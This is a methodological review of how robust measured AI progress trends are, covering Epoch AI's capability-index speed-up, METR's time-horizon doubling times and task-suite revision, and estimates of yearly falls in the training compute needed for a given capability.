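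Epoch AI tested whether each winning curve kept its lead when single observations were left out, or blocks of 10% of the days in the daily series. Another curve counted among the best performers if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, beating it in one trial is enough. This makes the check fairly strict about models and dates, but it doesn't test the effect of leaving out a benchmark.

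The test also relies partly on hindsight. Reasoning models did not yet exist in June 2024, so a forecaster then would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Epoch AI added that line knowing what had happened, so its success shows that the distinction describes the data well, but is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

The three positive results are also not independent. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME make up most of the mathematics index and are part of the ECI too. Many of the same models appear in all three measures. The time horizon uses separate tasks, but most involve software. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller for work that is harder to check automatically.

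WeirdML is the only one of the four without a speed-up. It gives models just five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Recent training has not concentrated on that kind of work, which may explain the steady trend. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a speed-up could easily have missed a moderate change and can't show that progress on such tasks stayed steady.

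### The refit that would test the benchmarks

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch AI reports a leave-one-benchmark-out check or a benchmark bootstrap of the slope ratio. *A Rosetta Stone* used 100 random subsets to test the single overall slope, which can stay the same while the ratio changes. The public scores are enough to test the ratio directly, as follows.

1. Take the table behind one published version of the ECI and reproduce its slope ratio, once with the break fixed at April 2024, once with the date chosen by the fit, and once with the models divided by type.
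2. Remove one benchmark, apply the Epoch AI coverage rule again, and refit the whole index.
3. Select the frontier models again and record all three ratios, the size of any jump, and the number of benchmarks that still link 2023 models to those of 2025.
4. Repeat this for every benchmark, for the mathematics tests as a group, for the programming tests as a group, and for equally large random groups.
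5. Bootstrap over the benchmarks, with at least 1,000 draws, to get an interval for each ratio.
6. Simulate steady progress with the same models, dates and empty cells, and run the whole procedure on it to see how often a ratio as large as the published one arises by chance.

With the earlier least-squares fit, 1,000 bootstrap draws at five seconds each would take less than an hour and a half. The ratio does not depend on the scale's unit, so the analyst can compare it across refits without converting.

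If the ratio stayed near 2 in every leave-one-out refit, with a bootstrap interval clearly above 1, that would answer the concern about individual benchmarks. If removing the mathematics tests brought the ratio close to 1 and removing random groups of the same size did not, the speed-up would be mainly in mathematics. The simulation in the last step would give a false-positive rate for the actual data, replacing the general rate of 38%.

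### Did the tests change along with the models?

A harder objection is that new benchmarks may have shifted what the index measures as capability towards the skills that were improving fastest. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and from 2024 onwards many new ones concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are particularly good at these tasks.

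Suppose models have two skills. Knowledge improves by 0.3 units a year and reasoning by 0.9, both at a constant rate. If the tests that separate models in 2023 give reasoning a weight of 10%, the index rises by 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36 a year. If the tests that separate models in 2025 give it 60%, the index rises by 0.66 a year. The slope ratio is about 1.8, although neither skill has sped up.

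The time horizon could contain a similar effect. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks that require many correct steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task with 30 independent steps rises from 21% to 40%. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a sudden acceleration as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. The bend in the time horizon, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024, would then reflect the same distortion and would not confirm the bend in the ECI.

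Some evidence supports this view. By one estimate, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as we would expect if newer tests better matched the strengths of newer models. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope and involves no change of tests, shows no speed-up. The mathematics index, by contrast, includes both older and newer tests. But the same results would appear if reasoning models had brought a real speed-up in some areas and not in others, so they don't settle the question.

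One reply is that the shift may be appropriate. Harder work may require more reasoning, and an index ought then to give reasoning more weight at higher levels. The right weighting would depend on which abilities people want the index to measure, which refitting cannot determine. Another reply is that the formula already allows each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, so a steeper test does not create a bend if the same ability drives all the scores. The problem arises only if there are several abilities or if the shape of the score curve differs between benchmarks.

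Participants in the debate have suggested several tests of the speed-up. An analyst could refit the index with other curve shapes, score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, or use a set of benchmarks with roughly equal slopes. An analyst could also keep only benchmarks that cover the period on both sides of 2024, or group benchmarks by how much multi-step reasoning they need and give each group a constant weight. Even the main proponent of the objection expects the speed-up to survive a change of curve and to shrink only slightly when the index leaves out benchmarks newer than the models, so these refits would be more informative if the speed-up disappeared than if it survived.

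Leave-one-benchmark-out is a poor test of this objection, since dozens of similar new benchmarks would remain in every round. The group removals in step 4 test it better, provided the analyst also removes all reasoning-focused benchmarks released since 2024 and checks that enough links remain.

### Different developers, different dates

The frontier combines models from several developers, and they did not all speed up at once. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

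The scores from Epoch AI broadly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then by 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 13 a year until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then 22 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last model of each period. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on the reasoning line but only 4 of the 10 on the other line, so the ratio of their slopes partly reflects differences between companies.

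This pattern is also relevant to the objection about the tests. If the ECI scale were distorted at a fixed level of capability, every developer's trend should bend as its models pass that level. OpenAI's trend bent somewhere between 129 and 137. Anthropic's models passed through that range in 2024, but their clearest change came only near 147. A distortion at one fixed level therefore can't explain both bends. Tests that happened to suit OpenAI's models in 2024 still could, because they would favour one developer over another at the same level.

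### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculated its own slope ratios in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It used an internal version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, gives the ratios for three break points.

| Break at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
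|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three break points fall between September 2025 and February 2026, so these ratios concern a later speed-up than the one in 2024. The ratio more than doubles when the break is moved by a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so a slope over that period depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. That score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

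The summary includes only one numerical sensitivity check, which varies the break point. Anthropic also warned that different reasonable selections of benchmarks could emphasise or play down the model's strengths, but the summary gives no ratios for other selections, and outsiders cannot calculate them without the private scores. The internal scale has few links to the public one, so its points are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's.

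METR had access to more of this evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay worked from the published graph and fitted lines to several subsets of the models, such as public models only or the largest model of each generation. A jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data well. The exercise is informal, but it again illustrates that a jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart over a few months.

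### The record in late 2026

New scores have since risen above the 2024–2026 trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the ECI in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's September trend line, the expected score for that date was about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The new score is at the upper edge of what a steady trend allows and about five months ahead of the line.

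Adding this one score to the 13 reasoning models raises their slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. The switch to the Bayesian method that month probably explains little of the gap, because it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the result just one data point. It may be the start of another speed-up, but it adds very little to the case for a speed-up in 2024, because that case depends mainly on how fast models improved before that year.

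Pretraining loss doesn't rely on benchmarks, so it could help with the objection about changing tests. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code, so nobody could have adjusted the test to suit newer models.

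The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This break date is estimated from only 13 models, so the ratio is imprecise, although chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The loss shows no break in 2024, which matters more for the question of a 2024 speed-up.

That absence does not refute the earlier speed-up, because pretraining loss leaves out the stage of training that probably caused it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point gap must come from what happened after pretraining or from tests that reward it. The loss data cannot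 separate these two explanations, which are the ones in dispute.

The break in 2026 has competing explanations too. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements almost at once, so the sudden drop in loss would partly be catching up. METR researchers have suggested why the loss broke from its trend while the ECI did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on their note of 5 December. A model with a much better loss but less skill at using a long chain of reasoning could then score no higher on the ECI than the trend predicts.

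## Does the doubling time of task length hold?

METR measures every model against the same human working times, so its trend doesn't need benchmarks that link old models to new ones, though it relies on a few hundred tasks, most of them in software. The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The first version estimated 212 days.

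### How METR resamples its tasks

The tasks come in families, such as several variants of one exercise. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families, with between one and 20 tasks in each. One round of the bootstrap has these steps:

1. Draw 79 families with replacement.
2. From each drawn family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw with replacement from a model's attempts at it, of which there are usually six to eight.
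4. Recompute the task weights, refit the S-shaped success curve and read off the time horizon. A task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four families with one task each.
5. For the trend, recompute the doubling time from the frontier models' new horizons.

Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. They draw families first because similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together.

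The third step, resampling attempts, probably adds little to the interval's width. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The fitted curves would imply about 60% if attempts were independent. Resampling the attempts within those pairs changes nothing, so most of the width must come from resampling families and tasks.

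None of these steps resamples the models. Kwa and colleagues bootstrap the models only in a separate sensitivity analysis, which estimates when AI will reach a horizon of one working month. The interval of 166 to 240 days therefore describes how much the doubling time might change with other tasks of the same kind, but not with other models.

### What shared tasks do to a slope

All the models attempt the same tasks, and two tasks that take a person five hours can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI relative to the time they take a person, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

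A comparison of two models shows how much this helps. Suppose each horizon has a standard error of s, measured in doublings, and the two errors have a correlation of r. The standard error of the gap between the models is then

s × √(2(1 − r))

On the new suite, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, a gap of 6.5 doublings. Their published intervals imply an s of about 0.54 doublings. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the uncertainty in the gap would be 0.76 doublings, or 12% of the gap. It would fall to 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to zero if they were perfectly shared.

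The errors in the horizon estimates for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 probably have a correlation well below 1, because GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take minutes and Opus 4.5's on tasks that take hours. A suite could easily have short tasks that are unusually easy for AI and long ones that are unusually hard. The horizons of models released close together, such as o3 and GPT-5, depend on much the same tasks, so averaging over several of these models removes less error than if their errors were independent. Shared tasks therefore make the slope more certain when they affect horizons equally across the whole period, but less certain when they affect only one end of it.

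A bootstrap captures both effects only if each round uses the same drawn tasks for every model. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model when computing single-model intervals, which is fine, but the width of the published trend interval suggests that the trend bootstrap does share its draws. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. If the errors for the six models in the table below were independent, the interval would be about 113 to 155 days, and adding the other record-setting models would narrow it further. The published interval is wider, as expected if the same task draws shift the estimates for neighbouring models in the same direction. This is only a rough inference from the published figures.

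### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and re-estimated the horizons, which makes the revision a natural experiment. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53 of those it kept, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
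| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new suite. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so there are 26% more doublings per year. Much of this change came from new estimates for models that were already out, although *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, treated the faster growth as the most important news in the update.

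The two trends also use different sets of models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. We can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the models by using six models that set a record when they came out and have published estimates on both suites.

| Model | Release | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
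| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

A line through these six models gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 137 days on the new one. This drop is about as large as the published one, so the different sets of models explain little of the published drop. Almost three quarters of the change in slope comes from the lower estimates for the two versions of GPT-4, and the rest from the higher estimates for the 2025 models.

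The same calculation explains why the trend since 2019 did not change. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the longer trend uses their old estimates in both columns. The two GPT-4 versions are at the start of the shorter period, where lower values make the slope steeper, but near the middle of the longer one, where they have little effect on it. If we add the three older models to the six, the revision shortens the doubling time by only about five days. The 196 days are weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because the revision did not change the earliest estimates.

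METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to this change. When it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, each model's horizon was nearly the same.

### Is a change of this size just chance?

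The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily, with 155 tasks in common. Their estimates should therefore differ less than estimates from two independent suites would.

If the slope behaved like a plain average over tasks, the variance of the difference between the suites would be proportional to

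1/170 + 1/228 − 2 × 155/(170 × 228)

The typical difference would then be about 0.6 times the old suite's standard error. The actual change, in doublings per year, was about 2.1 standard errors. Even if we count all 53 edited tasks as new, the typical difference would be only about 0.9 standard errors. This calculation is rough because it ignores task families and the extra influence of long tasks on recent models. Still, the change looks too large to be explained by randomly swapping similar tasks.

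METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it did not select them by rigid criteria. The bootstrap can't measure the effect of such a change, since it redraws only tasks already in the suite. METR considers the new suite an improvement. It contains more long tasks, and the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

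The doubling time on the new suite depends partly on which of the six models are included. In a leave-one-out check, it is 112 days without the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 151 days without the November version. Removing any one of the other four gives between 136 and 140 days. METR's full series, which also includes models from 2024, is less sensitive to removing a single model, but like the capability indices, it depends on GPT-4 for its starting level.

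### From one model's horizon to the trend

The choice of tasks is the main uncertainty in a single model's horizon. In METR's sensitivity note of March 2026, for example, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change is within 5% to 10%.

Almost all of the fall comes from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.5 never did. Because the tasks are public, Opus 4.6 could have seen the answers in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can affect one horizon estimate.

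The doubling time changes far less. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models, at just under 12 hours, gives a doubling time of 132 days. Lowering the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40% and leaving the others unchanged raises the doubling time to 137 days. The change is small because a 40% cut is about 0.7 doublings, while eight doublings separate GPT-4 from Opus 4.6.

Errors that affect all the recent models matter more, and several of METR's findings point the same way:

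- Correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.
- Other plausible success curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers them by 10% to 15%.
- Allowing for errors in the recorded human times could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

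Each correction lowers the end of the series more than the beginning, which makes the trend less steep. If the estimates for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were all 35% too high, the doubling time would rise from 132 to 143 days. The corrections overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the problem.

To choose among possible curves, METR fitted each one without a given model's attempts on one task family, then predicted those attempts, and repeated this for every model and family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. Zhu ran a similar prediction test on benchmarks. Testing whether any single family drives the trend would require removing each of the 79 families in turn, for all models at once, and recomputing the doubling time. METR publishes the data and code needed to do this.

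### If the human times are wrong

METR treats each task's human time as known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler tested that assumption by allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and times that METR had only estimated. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

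A simple formula shows why the trend is so much steadier. Suppose the correct length of a task is related to its recorded length by

correct length = c × (recorded length)^k

The constant c scales every task length by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. The exponent k stretches the logarithmic scale, so the correct doubling time is the recorded one divided by k. Only errors that grow or shrink with task length can change the trend.

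ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that can't be checked with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easier ones. Suppose the times were right for tasks of a few minutes but should have been 50% longer for tasks of about five hours. The gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would then be 7.1 doublings instead of 6.5, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 120.

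A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian let the difficulty of tasks for AI vary freely with task length and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out tasks better than METR's. It also substantially changed model horizons between two and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original intervals.

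Both GPT-4 versions are in this range, where difficulty changes so little with length that changing a few tasks can shift a model's horizon a long way. This may help explain why the January revision lowered their horizons so much. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The smooth trend may therefore describe growth in ability on this suite better than growth in task length.

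### Replacing the whole suite

Resampling METR's tasks always produces another suite of mostly software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), a comparison that added nine existing benchmarks, comes closest to using a completely different suite.

For most of these benchmarks, the researchers had public scores but no human times recorded under test conditions. Where they had scores for separate groups of tasks, they fitted a success curve much as before. Where they had only an overall percentage, they assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in METR's own suite and solved for the horizon.

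| Area | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

The rates in the first two rows are similar, even though computer use was about two years behind. Driving was a clear exception, but the estimate comes from drivers' own records, and METR believes Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. For video, the length of a clip hardly affected whether models answered correctly, so a time horizon had no clear meaning. METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

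The range of two to six months is wider than the interval from METR's own suite, and some of the difference must be noise. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the researchers assumed that easy, medium and hard problems typically take eight, 20 and 40 minutes, based on how long one of them had needed when practising for job interviews. If hard problems take ten times as long as easy ones, instead of five, the logarithmic time scale is stretched by a factor of 1.4 and the correct doubling time is about 30% shorter.

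The source of the human task times can greatly affect the estimated doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suggest that the people who estimated SWE-bench Verified's task times underestimated them most for the easiest tasks, which would make growth look too fast. To explain the whole difference, the estimates would have to turn a true tenfold difference in task length into a hundredfold one. That seems a large error, so progress was probably faster on SWE-bench Verified than on their suite.

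The benchmarks also share possible biases. A critic writing on Transformer, a news site about AI, objects that many of the task times are guesses, that the tasks are just as artificial as METR's and that developers tune their models for all of them. On this view, agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence about other work. METR similarly says that researchers may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would bias the whole comparison towards fast growth.

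The objection is strong against applying the doubling time to work in general, but weaker against the narrower claim that METR's software tasks are not a special case. Computer use and contest mathematics require different skills, and an accidental feature of METR's suite would not explain why models improve at them at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues also divided their tasks by how "messy" they were, for example whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at similar rates on both groups.

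### The ceiling and the November 2026 suite

By early 2026, the best models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it can't distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

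Even across this interval, the doubling time changes fairly little. For the seven models, it is 141 days with Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours and 116 days with Opus 4.6 at 66 hours. The effect would be much larger on a trend that starts in 2024 or 2025, because that trend would span fewer doublings.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning about measurements above 16 hours. When METR last updated the page, it had no estimates for several other new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A frontier trend from this suite therefore becomes unreliable in the spring of 2026, because the tasks are too short and some models that may be at the frontier are missing.

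METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

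That is about 110 days, close to the lower end of January's interval for the trend since 2023. The new suite extends the old one, so the result is not an independent replication, but it does show that the rapid growth was not an artefact of the old suite's ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not rise with length for longer tasks as it does for shorter ones. If difficulty levelled off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, horizons would grow quickly with little gain in ability.

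For self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, the checks support a doubling time of roughly three and a half to five and a half months since 2023. This range covers the central estimates from both the old and new suites, as well as the effects of dropping single models and of large errors in the latest horizons. The choice of period matters at least as much as any of these. The average doubling time since 2019 is six and a half months, while estimates since 2024 are around three to three and a half. Epoch AI's comparison of curves also favoured a change of pace in late 2024 over a steady rate, so no single doubling time describes the whole record.

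The data are even weaker evidence of how long the current pace will last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the results from the January suite. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Resampling the tasks would not show which one is right, because the curves differ mainly beyond the dates the data cover.

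The November update also included tests of work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single round of tests, so they do not show whether judgement is improving more slowly.

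## Do estimates of falling training-compute needs hold?

Developers can train a model of a given capability with far less computing power than a few years ago because they have found better algorithms and training data. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The difference matters to regulators who set rules by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. After two years, a model that once needed 1,000 units of compute would need about 110 at the lower rate and less than one at the higher.

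### From an index to a yearly saving

Ho and colleagues derive the saving from the capability scores of their stitched index. They assume that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The number k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, which they attribute to algorithms and data. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. Setting the capability of an old and a new model equal and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

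yearly saving = exp(Δb / k)

To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe, so that compute is the main difference between the models. Three families had enough data, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each, and the average k is 0.168. They then subtract k × log F from each model's capability to get its b, and fit a line through the b values of frontier models, excluding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. The line rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

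A small change in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. A lower k makes the divisor smaller, and it also raises Δb, since compute then explains less of the year's improvement. If capability rises by ΔC a year and compute grows by a factor of G, the formula becomes

yearly saving = exp(ΔC / k) / G

The published figures fit a ΔC of about 0.6 and a G of about 6. With those values, lowering k by 10% raises the saving from 6-fold to almost 9-fold.

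### One family at a time

Ho and colleagues also repeated the calculation with k from each family alone.

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Together the intervals span 1 to 50, where 1 means no saving. Even so, each interval reflects only the scatter of b around its trend and treats k as known, although k comes from a line through four models.

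Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Leaving out one family at a time and averaging k over the other two gives savings of roughly 4-fold without LLaMA 3.1, 7-fold without LLaMA and 9-fold without LLaMA 2. A jackknife on the logarithms of these figures gives a 95% interval from just below 1-fold to about 45-fold. Three families are too few for a trustworthy interval, but this one is at least as wide as the published span suggests.

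One remedy is to estimate k from every model with a known training compute, though this makes k too high and the saving too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The estimated k is 0.22, and the saving is 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5) for models at the capability frontier and 3.5-fold (2.6 to 4.8) for models with the highest b at their release.

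Adding the release date to the fit should improve the estimate, and it raises the saving to 20-fold (7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. But compute and release date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in this data. Resampling the models would show how much each estimate varies, but not which fit is right.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a related error that could go in either direction. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less, a fit will underestimate the value of scale and overestimate progress in algorithms. Whitfill examined the standard estimate of about 3-fold a year for pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The fit behind it implies a much weaker benefit from extra data than controlled experiments do,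 with an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.37. If selection explained the whole gap, the growth rate would be about nine times too high, and the true saving only about 1.1-fold a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Comparing models within one family largely avoids the problem, which is a good reason to accept the noisier estimate of k.

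### The 60-fold estimate

A more direct method, which doesn't require k, is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute that has reached it. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix and found savings of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Moving the capability range from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 lowered the estimate from 300-fold to 10-fold, and they consider the method quite unreliable.

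Scher (2025) argues in the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that it deserves more weight because the family method uses only 12 models. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can train on the outputs of stronger models and already know that the goal is achievable.

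Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI, correcting a few, and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a plain average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on that index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher kept the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. A slope of 1 means the compute needed falls tenfold per year. The main analysis covers 80 models from 2023 to 2025 with reasonably reliable compute estimates. A weighted average of the slopes is 1.76, or 57-fold a year, and the median is 1.21, or 16-fold.

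Scher chose this index because it is simple and usually has ten scores for each model. Scher acknowledges that it probably favours recent models, because it includes tool-use tasks and two years earlier nobody trained models for those. Some of the older scores are estimates of unknown origin, but starting the analysis in July 2024 gives similar results.

The weights are subjective, and the threshold at 45 has a large influence. Dropping it lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 25-fold, while dropping any other threshold leaves the average between 47-fold and 76-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had found the same sensitivity in image recognition. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every 0.7 months for 88%.

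### What happened when Scher dropped models

Scher also ran a leave-one-out check on models. At each threshold, the check removes one model, lets other models take its place if they qualify, and refits the line. The table shows the slopes as yearly savings for the nine thresholds that count towards the weighted average.

| Threshold | Models on the line | Saving with all models | Lowest after removing one | Highest after removing one |
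|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 | 50 | 320 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 21 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

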